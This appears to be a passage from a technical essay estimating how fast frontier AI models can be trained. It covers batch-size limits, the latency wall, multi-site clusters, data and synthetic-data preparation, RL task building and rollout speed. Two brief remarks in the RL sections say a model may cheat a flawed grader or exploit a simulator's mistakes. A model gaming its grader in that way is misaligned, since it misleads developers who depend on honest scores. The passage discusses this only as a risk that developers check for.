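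To finish a step in one second, Meta would need about 98,000 H100s at the same utilisation. If it used all the extra chips for more replicas of the model, it would have 768 replicas instead of 128. The batch contains only 2,048 sequences, so each replica would get fewer than three on average, and a 16-stage pipeline would be idle about 85% of the time under the simple schedule. To reduce that idle time, Meta would have to use fewer stages, run tensor parallelism over the slower links between servers, split the sequences or use a bigger batch.

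Each step also has an absolute minimum duration, because each layer needs the output of the one before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for a matrix multiplication and the communication that goes with it. The multiplication accounts for about half of that, which is the shortest time they measured on an A100, however small the matrices. With two multiplications per layer in each direction, Llama's 126 layers need at least 4.5 milliseconds per step. At that speed, 975,000 steps would take 74 minutes.

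No one could get near 74 minutes with current chips. Doing all the arithmetic for a 16-million-token batch in 4.5 milliseconds would take more than 20 million H100s at Meta's utilisation. For a run of this size, the practical limits are how many chips can share a batch efficiently and how big the batch can be.

### How large a batch can be

Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. A gradient from a small batch is noisy because it depends heavily on which examples the batch contains. Doubling a small batch removes a lot of this noise, so the model can make about twice as much progress per step. When the batch is already big enough to give an accurate gradient, doubling it mostly repeats information.

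McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where this change happens. They defined a gradient noise scale, which is roughly the variance of the gradient between examples divided by the square of its average size. The best possible progress in one step is then

progress = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

Adding this up over a whole run gives a trade-off between the number of steps, *S*, and the number of examples, *E*, needed to reach a given loss:

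(*S*/*S*_min − 1)(*E*/*E*_min − 1) = 1

*S*_min is the number of steps needed with an unlimited batch, and *E*_min is the number of examples needed with a very small batch. The critical batch size is *E*_min/*S*_min, which should be close to the average noise scale. The table shows what the trade-off between steps and examples implies.

| Batch size, as a multiple of critical | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Data, as a multiple of the minimum |
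|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and uses 1.8 times as much data. A further tenfold increase cuts the number of steps by less than half and uses 5.5 times as much data. Since computation is proportional to data, the second increase would waste almost all the extra chips.

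The derivation relies on rough approximations, so the main evidence for it is how well it fits experiments. McCandlish and colleagues tested it on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten, across batch sizes ranging from tens of thousands of images to millions of time steps in Dota. They also found that the noise scale rises as a model improves, so a developer can use bigger batches later in a run. Batch size in RL for language models raises other problems, because rollouts take so long to generate.

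### More data allows bigger batches

The 2018 work tied the critical batch size to the loss. Bigger models trained on more data reach a lower loss, so it was unclear whether the extra parameters or the extra data made larger batches useful. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues separated the two in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024). They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and defined the critical batch size as the point where training needs 20% more data than it would with small batches.

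When model size and data increased together, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47 power of model size. With the data held at about 3 billion tokens, the exponent dropped to 0.087, so doubling the model raised the critical batch size by just 6%. With the model held at 302 million parameters, increasing the data raised the critical batch size about as fast as increasing both.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found nearly the same relationship with a different training method and about 400 models of up to 3.3 billion parameters:

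critical batch size = 0.0471 × tokens^0.462, in sequences of 2,048 tokens

They used the 2018 definition, the batch size at which training needs twice the minimum data. That makes their critical batch size five times the one Zhang and colleagues would report for the same run. Adjusted for this difference, the two formulas agree closely, with exponents of 0.462 and 0.47. Because the two teams used different data and training methods, this agreement is good evidence that critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data.

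For Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 120 million tokens, over seven times the batch size Meta used. The run would need about 400,000 steps and 24% more data than Meta used with batches of 48 million tokens, or about 230,000 steps and 76% more data with batches of 120 million. At one second per step, the run with the larger batches would take under three days but would need about 740,000 H100s.

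Those figures are a long extrapolation, because the largest training set in *Power Lines* had about 550 billion tokens and Llama's is almost 30 times bigger. A check against BERT, Google's 2018 language model, supports the formula, though on far less data. The formula predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for BERT, and researchers who had earlier tried to train it as fast as possible gained nothing by doubling the batch to 16.8 million.

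Training on more data takes more steps, even with bigger batches. If the critical batch size rises as the 0.46 power of data, steps rise as the 0.54 power, so ten times as much data needs about 3.5 times as many steps. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, ten times as much data also means ten times as many parameters, and so 100 times as much computation. The sequential part of training therefore grows much more slowly than total computation, which is why developers have been able to keep adding chips.

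A developer who wants to finish training quickly may do better with a smaller model trained on more data. At large batch sizes, Bergsma and colleagues found that models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter could beat models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter on both training time and computation. Smaller models take less time per step, and the extra data makes larger batches useful. This assumes the developer speeds up training mainly through data parallelism. If chips could share the work on each token perfectly, larger models would take no longer per step and would have the advantage instead.

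### New optimisers and changing batch sizes

The optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights, also affects how well large batches work. AdamW has been the standard for years. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, so that a few dominant directions don't take up most of the change.

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared the optimizers Muon and AdamW on 500-million-parameter models at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, and on larger models of up to 4 billion parameters. Muon needed less data to reach the same loss, and its relative advantage held steady or grew as batch size increased, even beyond AdamW's critical batch size. In one comparison, models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters all needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon to reach the same loss.

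The results show that the critical batch size depends partly on the optimiser, so a value measured with AdamW may be too low for a run that uses a different one. They don't include a new formula for the critical batch size, so a developer can't use them to calculate how much bigger a frontier run's batches could be with Muon.

The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each step, matters too. Many developers now keep it constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the 2018 trade-off fails during the constant phase. They trained five models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with batches of up to 7.5 million tokens. Smaller batches needed less data to reach a given loss early on, as expected, but larger batches needed less later in the run.

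Zhou and colleagues replaced the old curve with one that has a minimum batch size, below which the model never reaches the target loss, and an optimal batch size, which uses the least data. Both sizes rise during training, but they did not fit an exponent that would extrapolate them to frontier scale. Bergsma and colleagues lowered the learning rate throughout their runs, so their formula may not hold for a constant learning rate.

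Zhou and colleagues also tested raising the batch size during training, from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and then 6 million, changing it every 125 billion tokens. The resulting models were better than ones trained with a fixed batch of 4 million, but the advantage almost disappeared when the researchers reduced weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. The schedule doesn't directly save time, because its four stages take about 140,000 steps, compared with 125,000 at a fixed 4 million. A developer would gain time only by using the better results to stop training earlier.

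### When moving data takes longer than arithmetic

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined all these constraints to estimate the largest training run that can finish in three months without wasting much of the hardware. They treated a model as a stack of matrix multiplications and calculated how finely a developer can divide them.

Network speed sets a minimum size for each server's piece of a matrix. A server with eight H100s can do about 4 × 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations a second but can receive only 2 × 10¹¹ numbers a second from other servers. Arithmetic and communication take equally long when the piece measures about 26,400 by 26,400. If the piece is smaller, the chips have to wait for the network.

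Memory sets a minimum number of tokens. Each server has to process about 590 tokens at a time, or it spends longer moving numbers in and out of its memory than multiplying. The two minimum sizes fix the largest number of servers that can work efficiently on a dense model:

servers = batch size × parameters / (4 × layers × 26,400² × 590)

For Llama, with its batch of 16 million tokens, this gives about 31,000 servers, or 250,000 H100s. At the 40% utilisation Meta reached, they would finish the run in about four and a half days. The estimate is rough, because a twofold error in the size of the matrix pieces changes the number of servers fourfold.

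Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit for a three-month training run at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take roughly 2.5 million H100s running at full rated speed. They assumed 20 tokens per parameter, 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens. A more detailed simulation gave the same limit. Beyond that point, extra chips help less and less, and doubling their number makes training only about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast.

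The time each layer takes to respond sets a harder limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. A larger model needs more data and therefore more steps, so each step has to be shorter if the run is to finish on time. Eventually the time available per step falls below the minimum that the layers need:

parameters ≤ training time × batch size / (80 × layers × 9 microseconds)

The factor of 80 is 20 tokens per parameter times four multiplications per layer. A three-month run can train a model of at most about 400 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no matter how many chips are added.

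Both limits depend on the square of the training time, so they are much tighter for short runs. The next table applies the same formulas to other deadlines, with the batch size and number of layers unchanged.

| Time available | Largest efficient run on H100s (FLOP) | Latency wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 1 month | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 week | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁹ |
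| 1 day | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, could therefore take about a week at full rated speed, or 16 days at Meta's utilisation. Both figures are optimistic, because the calculation leaves out chip failures and assumes that tokens are always spread evenly across experts. A developer who wanted to finish the same run in a day would need larger batches, better links or a different model design, because just adding more H100s would be very inefficient.

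### How firm the limits are

The batch size is the biggest uncertainty. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows slowly, as the one-sixth power of computation. When Epoch AI reran the model with the faster growth that Zhang and colleagues measured, the point where utilisation falls rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even steeper formula from the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. Meta's 2024 Llama batches were already four times as large as the 4 million tokens in the basic calculation, and using Llama's batch size and number of layers raises the three-month limit to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

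Two independent teams have found that critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of data, so the original assumption looks too cautious. The limit for H100s is probably well above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A model with fewer, wider layers would raise the limit further, but there is little published evidence on how much that would reduce performance.

Newer chips don't automatically raise the limit. The H100's limit (2 × 10²⁸) was slightly lower than the older A100's (3 × 10²⁸) because its arithmetic had improved more than its memory and network. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph gave every H100 in the cluster links as fast as those inside a server, its limit rose to 4 × 10²⁹. Also cutting all delays to a tenth raised it to 5 × 10³¹.

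GB200 systems partly address this by connecting 72 chips with fast links instead of eight. Suppose each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, its memory has kept pace, and its connection to the wider network is no better. The formula then gives a three-month limit about 13 times higher, or 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the wider network has also kept pace, bandwidth is no longer the main problem, and delays begin to lower utilisation at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Vera Rubin's much faster arithmetic will lower the limit again unless its memory and links improve as much. Delays are the hardest part to fix. Epoch AI found that they had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware.

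The largest publicly known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The original limit is 40 times that, and the latency wall is 40,000 times. If training computation grew at its long-run rate of 4.2 times a year, runs would reach the original limit about two and a half years after Grok 4 and the latency wall after more than seven. Undisclosed runs may be larger than Grok 4, but one would have to be much larger for these limits to prevent it from finishing in three months. For now, a developer's limited supply of chips and power is a more likely reason for a run to last months.

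### Training in several places at once

A cluster for millions of chips would need more power than most single sites can get. Developers can spread a run over several buildings or regions, but the connections between them are slower than those inside a building. Meta's Prometheus cluster already spans several buildings. According to Meta, the machines in each building can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as the links out of it can carry. Most of the traffic therefore has to stay inside the buildings.

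Data parallelism suits this arrangement because replicas only need to exchange gradients once per step. Each building can add up its replicas' gradients and send a single set to the others. For a model the size of Llama, with four bytes per number, a set is 1.6 terabytes. Meta's connections between pairs of regions carry 16 to 48 petabits per second, so a run with one of them to itself would transfer a set in less than a millisecond.

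Distance also adds delay. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre. One such delay hardly matters in a six-second step, but splitting every matrix between two regions that far apart would require about 500 exchanges per step for Llama, adding at least 2.5 seconds of waiting. With good enough links, distant sites can work as one cluster if each holds complete replicas of the model. They still share one batch, so adding sites doesn't remove the limit set by the critical batch size.

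Few developers have connections like Meta's. Over a 1-terabit-per-second line, the 1.6-terabyte exchange takes 13 seconds, twice as long as a Llama training step. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes these exchanges less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average their changes and use the result to update a shared model, from which they all continue.

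If the sites in this example exchanged data every 100 steps, the delay would fall from 13 seconds per step to an average of 0.13. But the replicas drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them afterwards isn't the same as averaging gradients at every step, so the model may need more steps to reach the same loss. Since each step would take about 6 seconds instead of 19, the method would save time as long as it needed less than about three times as many steps. Over Meta's links, it would save almost no time, because there is hardly any delay to remove.

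## Preparing data and training tasks

Data can slow a training run if storage can't deliver it fast enough, or delay the start if the developer hasn't finished preparing it when the cluster is free. Slow delivery is mainly a problem for video and images, and engineers can usually fix it. Preparing good data takes weeks or months, but developers can do much of that work while an earlier model is still training.

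### Why text rarely slows a run

Chips have to wait if they use data faster than storage can supply it. Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, expresses this as a ratio:

data ratio = (batch size × size of each example × steps per second) / storage speed

Chips stall when they need data faster than it arrives. Reddi estimates that training on text typically needs less than 1 MB per second, assuming a single server. An eight-GPU server training an image-recognition model needs about 2 GB per second, at least 2,000 times as much.

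Even a huge text training run needs very little data bandwidth. Llama 3.1 405B processed 16 million tokens about every six seconds. At four bytes per token, that is 11 MB per second for all 16,384 chips, which one ordinary hard disk could supply.

Faulty software can still make text slow to process. Early in the training of its Trinity models, the American company Arcee AI found that its code for splitting text into tokens took minutes on some documents with very long strings of digits. The company fixed this without any retraining by rewriting one search pattern as three simpler stages (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*).

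### Where storage does cost time

*Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied five large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, on clusters of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 GPUs. One text job had a 20-terabyte data set, while a job that also used images, audio and video had a 6-petabyte data set, 300 times as large.

The delays came from decoding and resizing large videos, not from reading the data. For each step of the video job, a host took about 13 milliseconds on average to fetch its data, then five seconds to decode and resize it on ordinary processors. Hosts prepare the next batch while the chips work on the current one, and a step took 18 seconds, so an average batch caused no delay. But one host with a large video file needed 42 seconds to prepare its data, and a ten-minute video could take more than two minutes. Since every host has to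 wait for the slowest, ByteDance lost over 10,000 GPU-hours a day, equivalent to leaving more than 400 chips idle.

ByteDance used idle processors in its storage servers to decode each video shortly before the chips needed it. Decoding the videos in advance would have made them at least 40 times larger, and ByteDance would have had to redo the work whenever it changed the resolution or the number of frames. Using the idle processors cut stalls by 63% and raised utilisation by 10.8% in relative terms. The same gain would shorten a 60-day run to 54 days.

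Checkpoints cause delays for both text and video, because thousands of hosts request the same few files at once when a job restarts. One ByteDance job took 12.5 minutes to restart, including five minutes to download the checkpoint. On 100,000 chips with an interruption every 28 minutes, restarts that slow would take 45% of the time. Making 128 copies of the most requested files beforehand cut loading time by 41% in a test on 2,048 GPUs.

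Slow storage can also let a bad run continue for longer. ByteDance tests recent checkpoints on separate clusters, often in other data centres, while training continues. For one large model, a round of tests took more than four hours, and moving data took over half of that time. The tests caught 156 serious regressions in 30 days. Data delays alone wasted an average of 16,800 GPU-hours per regression, or 1.7 hours on a cluster of 10,000 chips. Copying checkpoints to the test clusters ahead of time reduced this to 4,000 GPU-hours.

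In July, Meta (2026) described how it had rebuilt its storage system. The old system found a file by searching several layers of databases, some in other regions, which could take hundreds of milliseconds. The new one needs a single lookup for each chunk of a file, and hosts then read the data directly from the storage servers. Spare memory in the GPU hosts holds the most popular data and serves about 80% of requests. Meta says the new system can feed AI jobs without stalling GPUs.

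Meta's storage rebuild probably saves more time for experiments than for frontier runs. Researchers used to copy their data to whichever region had free chips before starting a job, which could take hours. Hosts can now fetch data from other regions a few minutes before they need it. Loading times have fallen from hours to minutes, according to *Meta slashes AI loading times from hours to minutes after rebuilding storage* (Udinmwen, 2026). A few hours hardly matter to a run that lasts weeks, but most jobs at Meta are much smaller, and a researcher who has to wait three hours before each one can't try many ideas in a week.

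### From raw text to a training set

A developer building a training set first collects far more text than it will use. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. The team gathered openly licensed code from public repositories, removed duplicate files and added web pages that contain code. It also used synthetic material, such as summaries of programs and translations between programming languages.

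Filtering removes spam and weak writing, usually with a small model that scores each document. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared web pages that scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational quality with pages that scored 0 or 1. A model trained on the high-scoring pages averaged 11.8 points across 12 benchmarks, while an identical model trained on the low-scoring pages averaged 8.8.

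A developer can filter documents quickly by spreading them over thousands of processors. Deduplication takes more coordination because the software has to compare documents with each other. It can avoid checking every pair by computing a short fingerprint for each document and comparing only those whose fingerprints match.

The developer then has to decide how much of each kind of text to include. *LinMix* (2026) trained sets of 1,024 or 2,048 tiny models on different mixtures to predict which would work best. A model with 100 million parameters took 1.7 GPU-hours to train, so 1,024 GPUs could train 1,024 of them in under two hours. Checking a mixture on a model with 4 billion parameters took just over two days on 32 GPUs. The whole project used about 51,000 GPU-hours, which a cluster the size of Microsoft AI's could supply in six hours.

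Data mixtures also change as new sources arrive. *Olmix* (2026) updated its mixture five times, recalculating only the shares that each change affected. Revising a collection of PDFs took eight small training runs, while removing a source took none. The initial mixture and the five updates took 216 small training runs in total.

Broader research takes more compute. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues used more than 100,000 GPU-hours to train over 1,000 models and compare natural, synthetic and mixed data. That would still take only about four days on 1,024 GPUs, so the time people need to study the results is more likely to set the pace.

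### Generating a trillion synthetic tokens

Synthetic data is text written by a model. For pretraining, developers often ask a model to rewrite a web page in another form, such as a tutorial or a maths problem. Niklaus and colleagues made a data set of 486 billion tokens this way. They ran a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 H100s, each producing about 9,200 tokens a second, so the job took about six days of computing.

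As with training, the time for any other amount is the number of tokens divided by the cluster's total speed. The table gives the time for a trillion tokens. The larger model's speed comes from REWIRE, an earlier data set that Niklaus and colleagues use for comparison.

| | 1.7-billion-parameter writer | 70-billion-parameter writer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per chip-hour | 33 million | 1.1 million |
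| Chip-hours | 30,000 | 900,000 |
| Time on 100 H100s | 13 days | 1 year |
| Time on 2,048 H100s | 15 hours | 18 days |
| FLOP to write the tokens | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²³ |

The FLOP figures assume two operations per parameter per token and leave out the compute needed to read the original pages. Generating a trillion tokens with the larger writing model would take 0.4% of the FLOP used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B but over 3% of the chip-hours, because chips have much lower utilisation when generating text than when training.

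Using a larger model to write synthetic training text may not be worth the extra time. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from using writing models with more than about 1 billion parameters, even when they used the text to train models with 6.2 billion. Frontier models are much bigger, though, and might gain more from better writing. Mixing synthetic text with ordinary web pages worked better than using synthetic text alone.

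These estimates cover only the final text. In *It's All Training* (2026), producing the finished corpus took 6,145 of the project's 16,044 GPU-hours, and exploratory work took the rest. If the same proportion applied here, a trillion tokens from the small writer would need about 79,000 GPU-hours in all, or 38 hours on 2,048 H100s.

The table's two estimates can be checked against a real project, Arcee AI's Trinity Large. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, generated the model's synthetic text on clusters that peaked at 2,048 H100s. Arcee's *The Trinity Manifesto* puts the output at 10 trillion tokens in a month, while the later technical report by Sirovatka and colleagues puts it at just over 8 trillion. Those figures imply three to four days per trillion tokens, which is between the two estimates.

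### Building tasks for reinforcement learning

An RL task consists of an assignment, an environment to do it in, tools and a grader, as Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*. For a coding task, the assignment might be to fix a bug, the environment a copy of the program, the tools a command line, and the grader a set of tests that only a working fix will pass.

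Some graders are simple programs that check whether a number is correct or a spreadsheet has the right contents. Much office work has no single correct answer, so developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a person or another model uses to score the attempt.

Mistakes in a grader can ruin a task, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including cheating. As a basic check, developers can run the grader on a correct solution and several wrong ones. They can also read high-scoring attempts to see whether the model did the work.

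The task also has to be hard enough to teach the model something, but not so hard that the model never succeeds. The only way to check the difficulty is to have the model try the task many times. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 44% chance of failing 16 in a row, so a handful of failures doesn't show that a task is impossible. Today's models are so capable that experts usually spend their time making tasks harder.

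Preparing data and training tasks takes a lot of skilled labour. Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL tasks, pays software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects each to produce one good task a week, or about $8,000 in salary per task. Kan and colleagues report that frontier developers pay $5,000 or more for a decent coding task. Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data, logged 2.5 million hours of their work in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers. At its recent average pay of just over $100 an hour, that would cost roughly $250 million.

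In May, Meta announced that about 3,000 engineers would build tasks and environments full-time. If they worked at the pace Mechanize expects, they could make 10,000 tasks in just over three weeks, while a team of 100 would need almost two years. Unlike training steps, tasks can be built in parallel, so a company can save time by hiring more people.

Models already do part of the work. According to Kan and colleagues, a model can draft most of a rubric from thousands of recordings of people doing similar jobs, but a person still reviews it and decides how much each criterion counts. Meta has started recording its employees' screens, keyboards and mouse movements, which can provide such recordings. Kan and colleagues are outside analysts, so the leading developers may have automated more than they describe.

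Pretraining text is easier to automate than RL tasks because it can contain more mistakes, whereas a wrong answer key in RL would reward the model for wrong answers. When Niklaus and colleagues had small models write maths problems, only 68% of one model's outputs included a complete solution. Its text still produced better results than text from another model whose outputs always had separate problem and solution sections, probably because the first model's text was more varied.

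### When data work delays a model

Developers can usually keep data preparation from delaying a new model by reusing most of their previous data set. DatologyAI reports that Arcee's corpus grew from 8 trillion tokens to 10 trillion and then 20 trillion across three generations of models in nine months. DatologyAI sells data preparation and has an interest in making it look fast, but Arcee's technical report confirms that the second corpus reused the first and added mathematics and code.

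The data don't all have to be ready when pretraining starts either. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 65% of its tokens in the first phase of pretraining, 20% in the second and 15% in the third. The company's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that pretraining took 33 days. At a steady pace, the second phase would have begun around day 21 and the third around day 28.

Suppose such a data set takes 30 days to prepare. Preparing all of it before a 33-day run would bring the total to 63 days. If the data is prepared in the order the run will use it, training can start when the first phase is ready, after about 20 days, and the total falls to about 53. Arcee may have saved time in a similar way, since Trinity Large was already training when Arcee published its account of the month of data generation.

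Starting early can lead to compromises. Arcee had to finalize Trinity's token vocabulary before it had finished collecting text in other languages. As a result, Trinity needs about 12% more tokens for Chinese text than DeepSeek's R1, and Arcee couldn't correct this without retraining the model.

Generating synthetic data can delay a training run if both need the same chips. A developer with a single cluster of 2,048 H100s would have to postpone pretraining by 18 days to generate a trillion tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model. Developing a new data recipe can add even more time. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on 1,024 H100s. That figure excludes research on new ideas, which the model's developers expect could extend the timeline substantially.

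RL tasks are harder to finish in advance because their difficulty depends on the new model. People can write them during pretraining and test them on the previous model, but some will be too easy for the new one. Kan and colleagues note that a good coding task in July 2026 would have the model coordinate several AI agents, which was not yet part of coding work seven months earlier. Developers can also test tasks on early checkpoints of the new model, if those checkpoints are good enough to attempt the tasks. Testing that needs the finished base model has to wait until pretraining ends, and replacing the tasks that fail can then delay RL.

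## Reinforcement learning and the speed of rollouts

Once the tasks are ready, the length of an RL run depends largely on how quickly the model can attempt them. Pretraining text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In RL, the model has to generate each rollout one token at a time, and the next update often has to wait for the results. A long rollout can take hours, and adding chips hardly shortens it.

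### One cycle of RL

A cycle starts with a batch of tasks. The generating chips run copies of the current model, which produce several rollouts for each task. During a rollout, the model may use tools, for example to run a program and read its output. When the rollout ends, a grader scores it. The training software then compares rollouts of the same task, updates the weights and sends them to the generating chips, which start on the next batch.

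Thousands of rollouts can run at once, and graders can score the early finishers while the others continue. Within a rollout, though, each token depends on all the earlier ones, and the model usually has to wait for a tool to finish before it can go on. In the strictest kind of RL, called on-policy, every rollout must also come from the latest weights, so one cycle can't start until the previous one has ended. That gives

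training time = number of updates × (slowest rollout + scoring + weight update + sending weights)

Generation usually takes most of the cycle. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using 32 GB200s. An average cycle took 185 seconds, including 134 seconds to generate rollouts. Recalculating the probability of each generated token took 18 seconds, updating the weights took 31, and loading data and sending weights took about 2.

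Coding tasks take much longer. *Dockerless* (2026) measured an average of 2,308 seconds, or 38 minutes, per coding rollout. Scoring added only 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the grader. The slowest rollouts, which ran almost to the time limit, determined how fast training went.

### Why extra chips barely speed up a single rollout

To generate a token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory and does only about two operations with each one. A dense model with 35 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 35 gigabytes. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the weights takes about 10 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.04 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed. Memory bandwidth therefore limits a single rollout to just under 100 tokens a second on this chip, and the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time.

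A chip can make better use of each read by applying the weights to many rollouts at once. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found in *PipelineRL* that the number of tokens an H100 produced per second with a 7-billion-parameter model rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous rollouts, up to 128. So if a developer spreads the same rollouts over twice as many chips, each chip has fewer to work on but takes nearly as long to finish them.

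Part of the time it takes to collect rollouts is fixed, regardless of how many are collected. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent collected 256 rollouts in 39 seconds and 1,024 in 68 seconds on the same hardware. A straight line through those two points gives a fixed 29 seconds plus about 0.04 seconds per rollout. Spreading the rollouts over more chips can reduce the second part, but the 29 seconds would remain.

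Splitting the model itself over several chips makes a single rollout faster, because each chip reads only part of the weights. But the chips then have to combine their results in every layer. For training, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed 9 microseconds for each multiplication and its communication. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers take at least 2.3 milliseconds per token, which limits a rollout to about 440 tokens a second, however many chips share the work. Well before a rollout reaches that speed, most of the chips' arithmetic capacity goes unused.

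### How long a thousand updates take

A model can realistically generate a million tokens on a difficult task. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 generated about that many on tasks that take people an hour and a half.

At 100 tokens per second, a rollout of a million tokens takes 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. If 1,000 updates have to happen one after another, and each needs at least one rollout of this length, the run takes 116 days. At 1,000 tokens per second, it takes 12 days. Both figures leave out the time for scoring and for the updates.

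Faster generation helps much less if the model has to wait for something else. The table adds a single wait to each million-token rollout.

| Wait during each rollout | 1,000 updates at 100 tokens/s | 1,000 updates at 1,000 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 days | 12 days |
| One-hour software build | 157 days | 53 days |
| One-day experiment | 3.1 years | 2.8 years |

Generating tokens ten times as fast cuts the run's duration by about two-thirds if the run includes a one-hour build, but by only about a tenth if it includes a one-day experiment, such as a laboratory test or the training of another model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that each tool call in tasks involving model training takes orders of magnitude longer than running ordinary software tests.

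Models spend much of their time waiting, even on routine programming tasks. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that, across 144 coding tasks, the models' own work took 40–45% of the elapsed time, setting up the software environment took 31–48%, and running tools took 13–24%. An infinitely fast model would therefore finish these tasks less than twice as fast as current ones. Developers can prepare some environments in advance, but the model still has to wait for the tests it runs on its own code.

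Another way to avoid waiting is to predict the result. *SWE-World* (2026) trained language models to predict what a program or its tests would output, so a coding model could practise without running the real software. However, the coding model may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. A prediction also can't replace a laboratory experiment whose result nobody knows.

### Training on slightly outdated rollouts

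On-policy training leaves many chips idle while the longest rollouts finish. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) removed most of this waiting by running generation and training at the same time on separate chips. Three-quarters of the chips generate rollouts continuously, and the rest update the weights whenever they have a full batch. In an example from the paper's conference slides, a single two-hour rollout would otherwise hold up a batch of ten-minute rollouts.

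This is called asynchronous RL. In the AReaL experiments, it cut the time for 250 updates to a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.0 hours to 14.8, a speed-up of 2.8 times. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it cut the time for 60 updates from 51.1 hours to 31.1, or 1.6 times. Each pair of runs used the same number of chips and ended with nearly the same score. The two models learned different tasks, so model size may not explain why the larger one had a smaller speed-up.

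The price is that some rollouts come from old weights. By the time the trainer uses a long rollout, it may have updated the model several times since that rollout began. If a developer allows a rollout to be at most *L* updates behind, then *L* + 1 updates can take place during the time one rollout needs:

training time ≥ updates × time per rollout / (*L* + 1)

With a limit of eight, 1,000 updates take 13 days instead of 116, if there are enough chips to generate nine batches at the same time.

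Training on outdated rollouts can make a model perform worse, because they show how an earlier version behaved. Fu and colleagues tested this on a set of competition maths problems, where the on-policy model scored 42.0%. When rollouts could be up to four updates old and no correction was made, the score dropped to 23.3%. They then changed the training rule to account for which version of the model had written each token, and to limit how far each update could move the model from its recent weights instead of its old ones. With this correction, the score was 42.2% at a limit of four updates, 41.0% at eight and 36.9% with no limit.

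Piché and colleagues also replaced the weights in the middle of rollouts. Their generating chips pause briefly to load each new version, then continue from the same token, so nearly up-to-date weights produce the later parts of a rollout. On 128 H100s, a 7-billion-parameter model reached the same performance about twice as fast as with the best stable version of conventional RL. They partly estimated the conventional system's speed, so the factor of two is approximate. Doubling the number of chips lets this system process about twice as many rollouts an hour, but the oldest tokens in each rollout are then twice as many updates behind.

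Eight updates may be a reasonable limit for tasks like these. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried several limits with Piché and colleagues' method and also found that eight worked best. But these experiments used rollouts of at most a few tens of thousands of tokens, and the best limit may be different for million-token rollouts.

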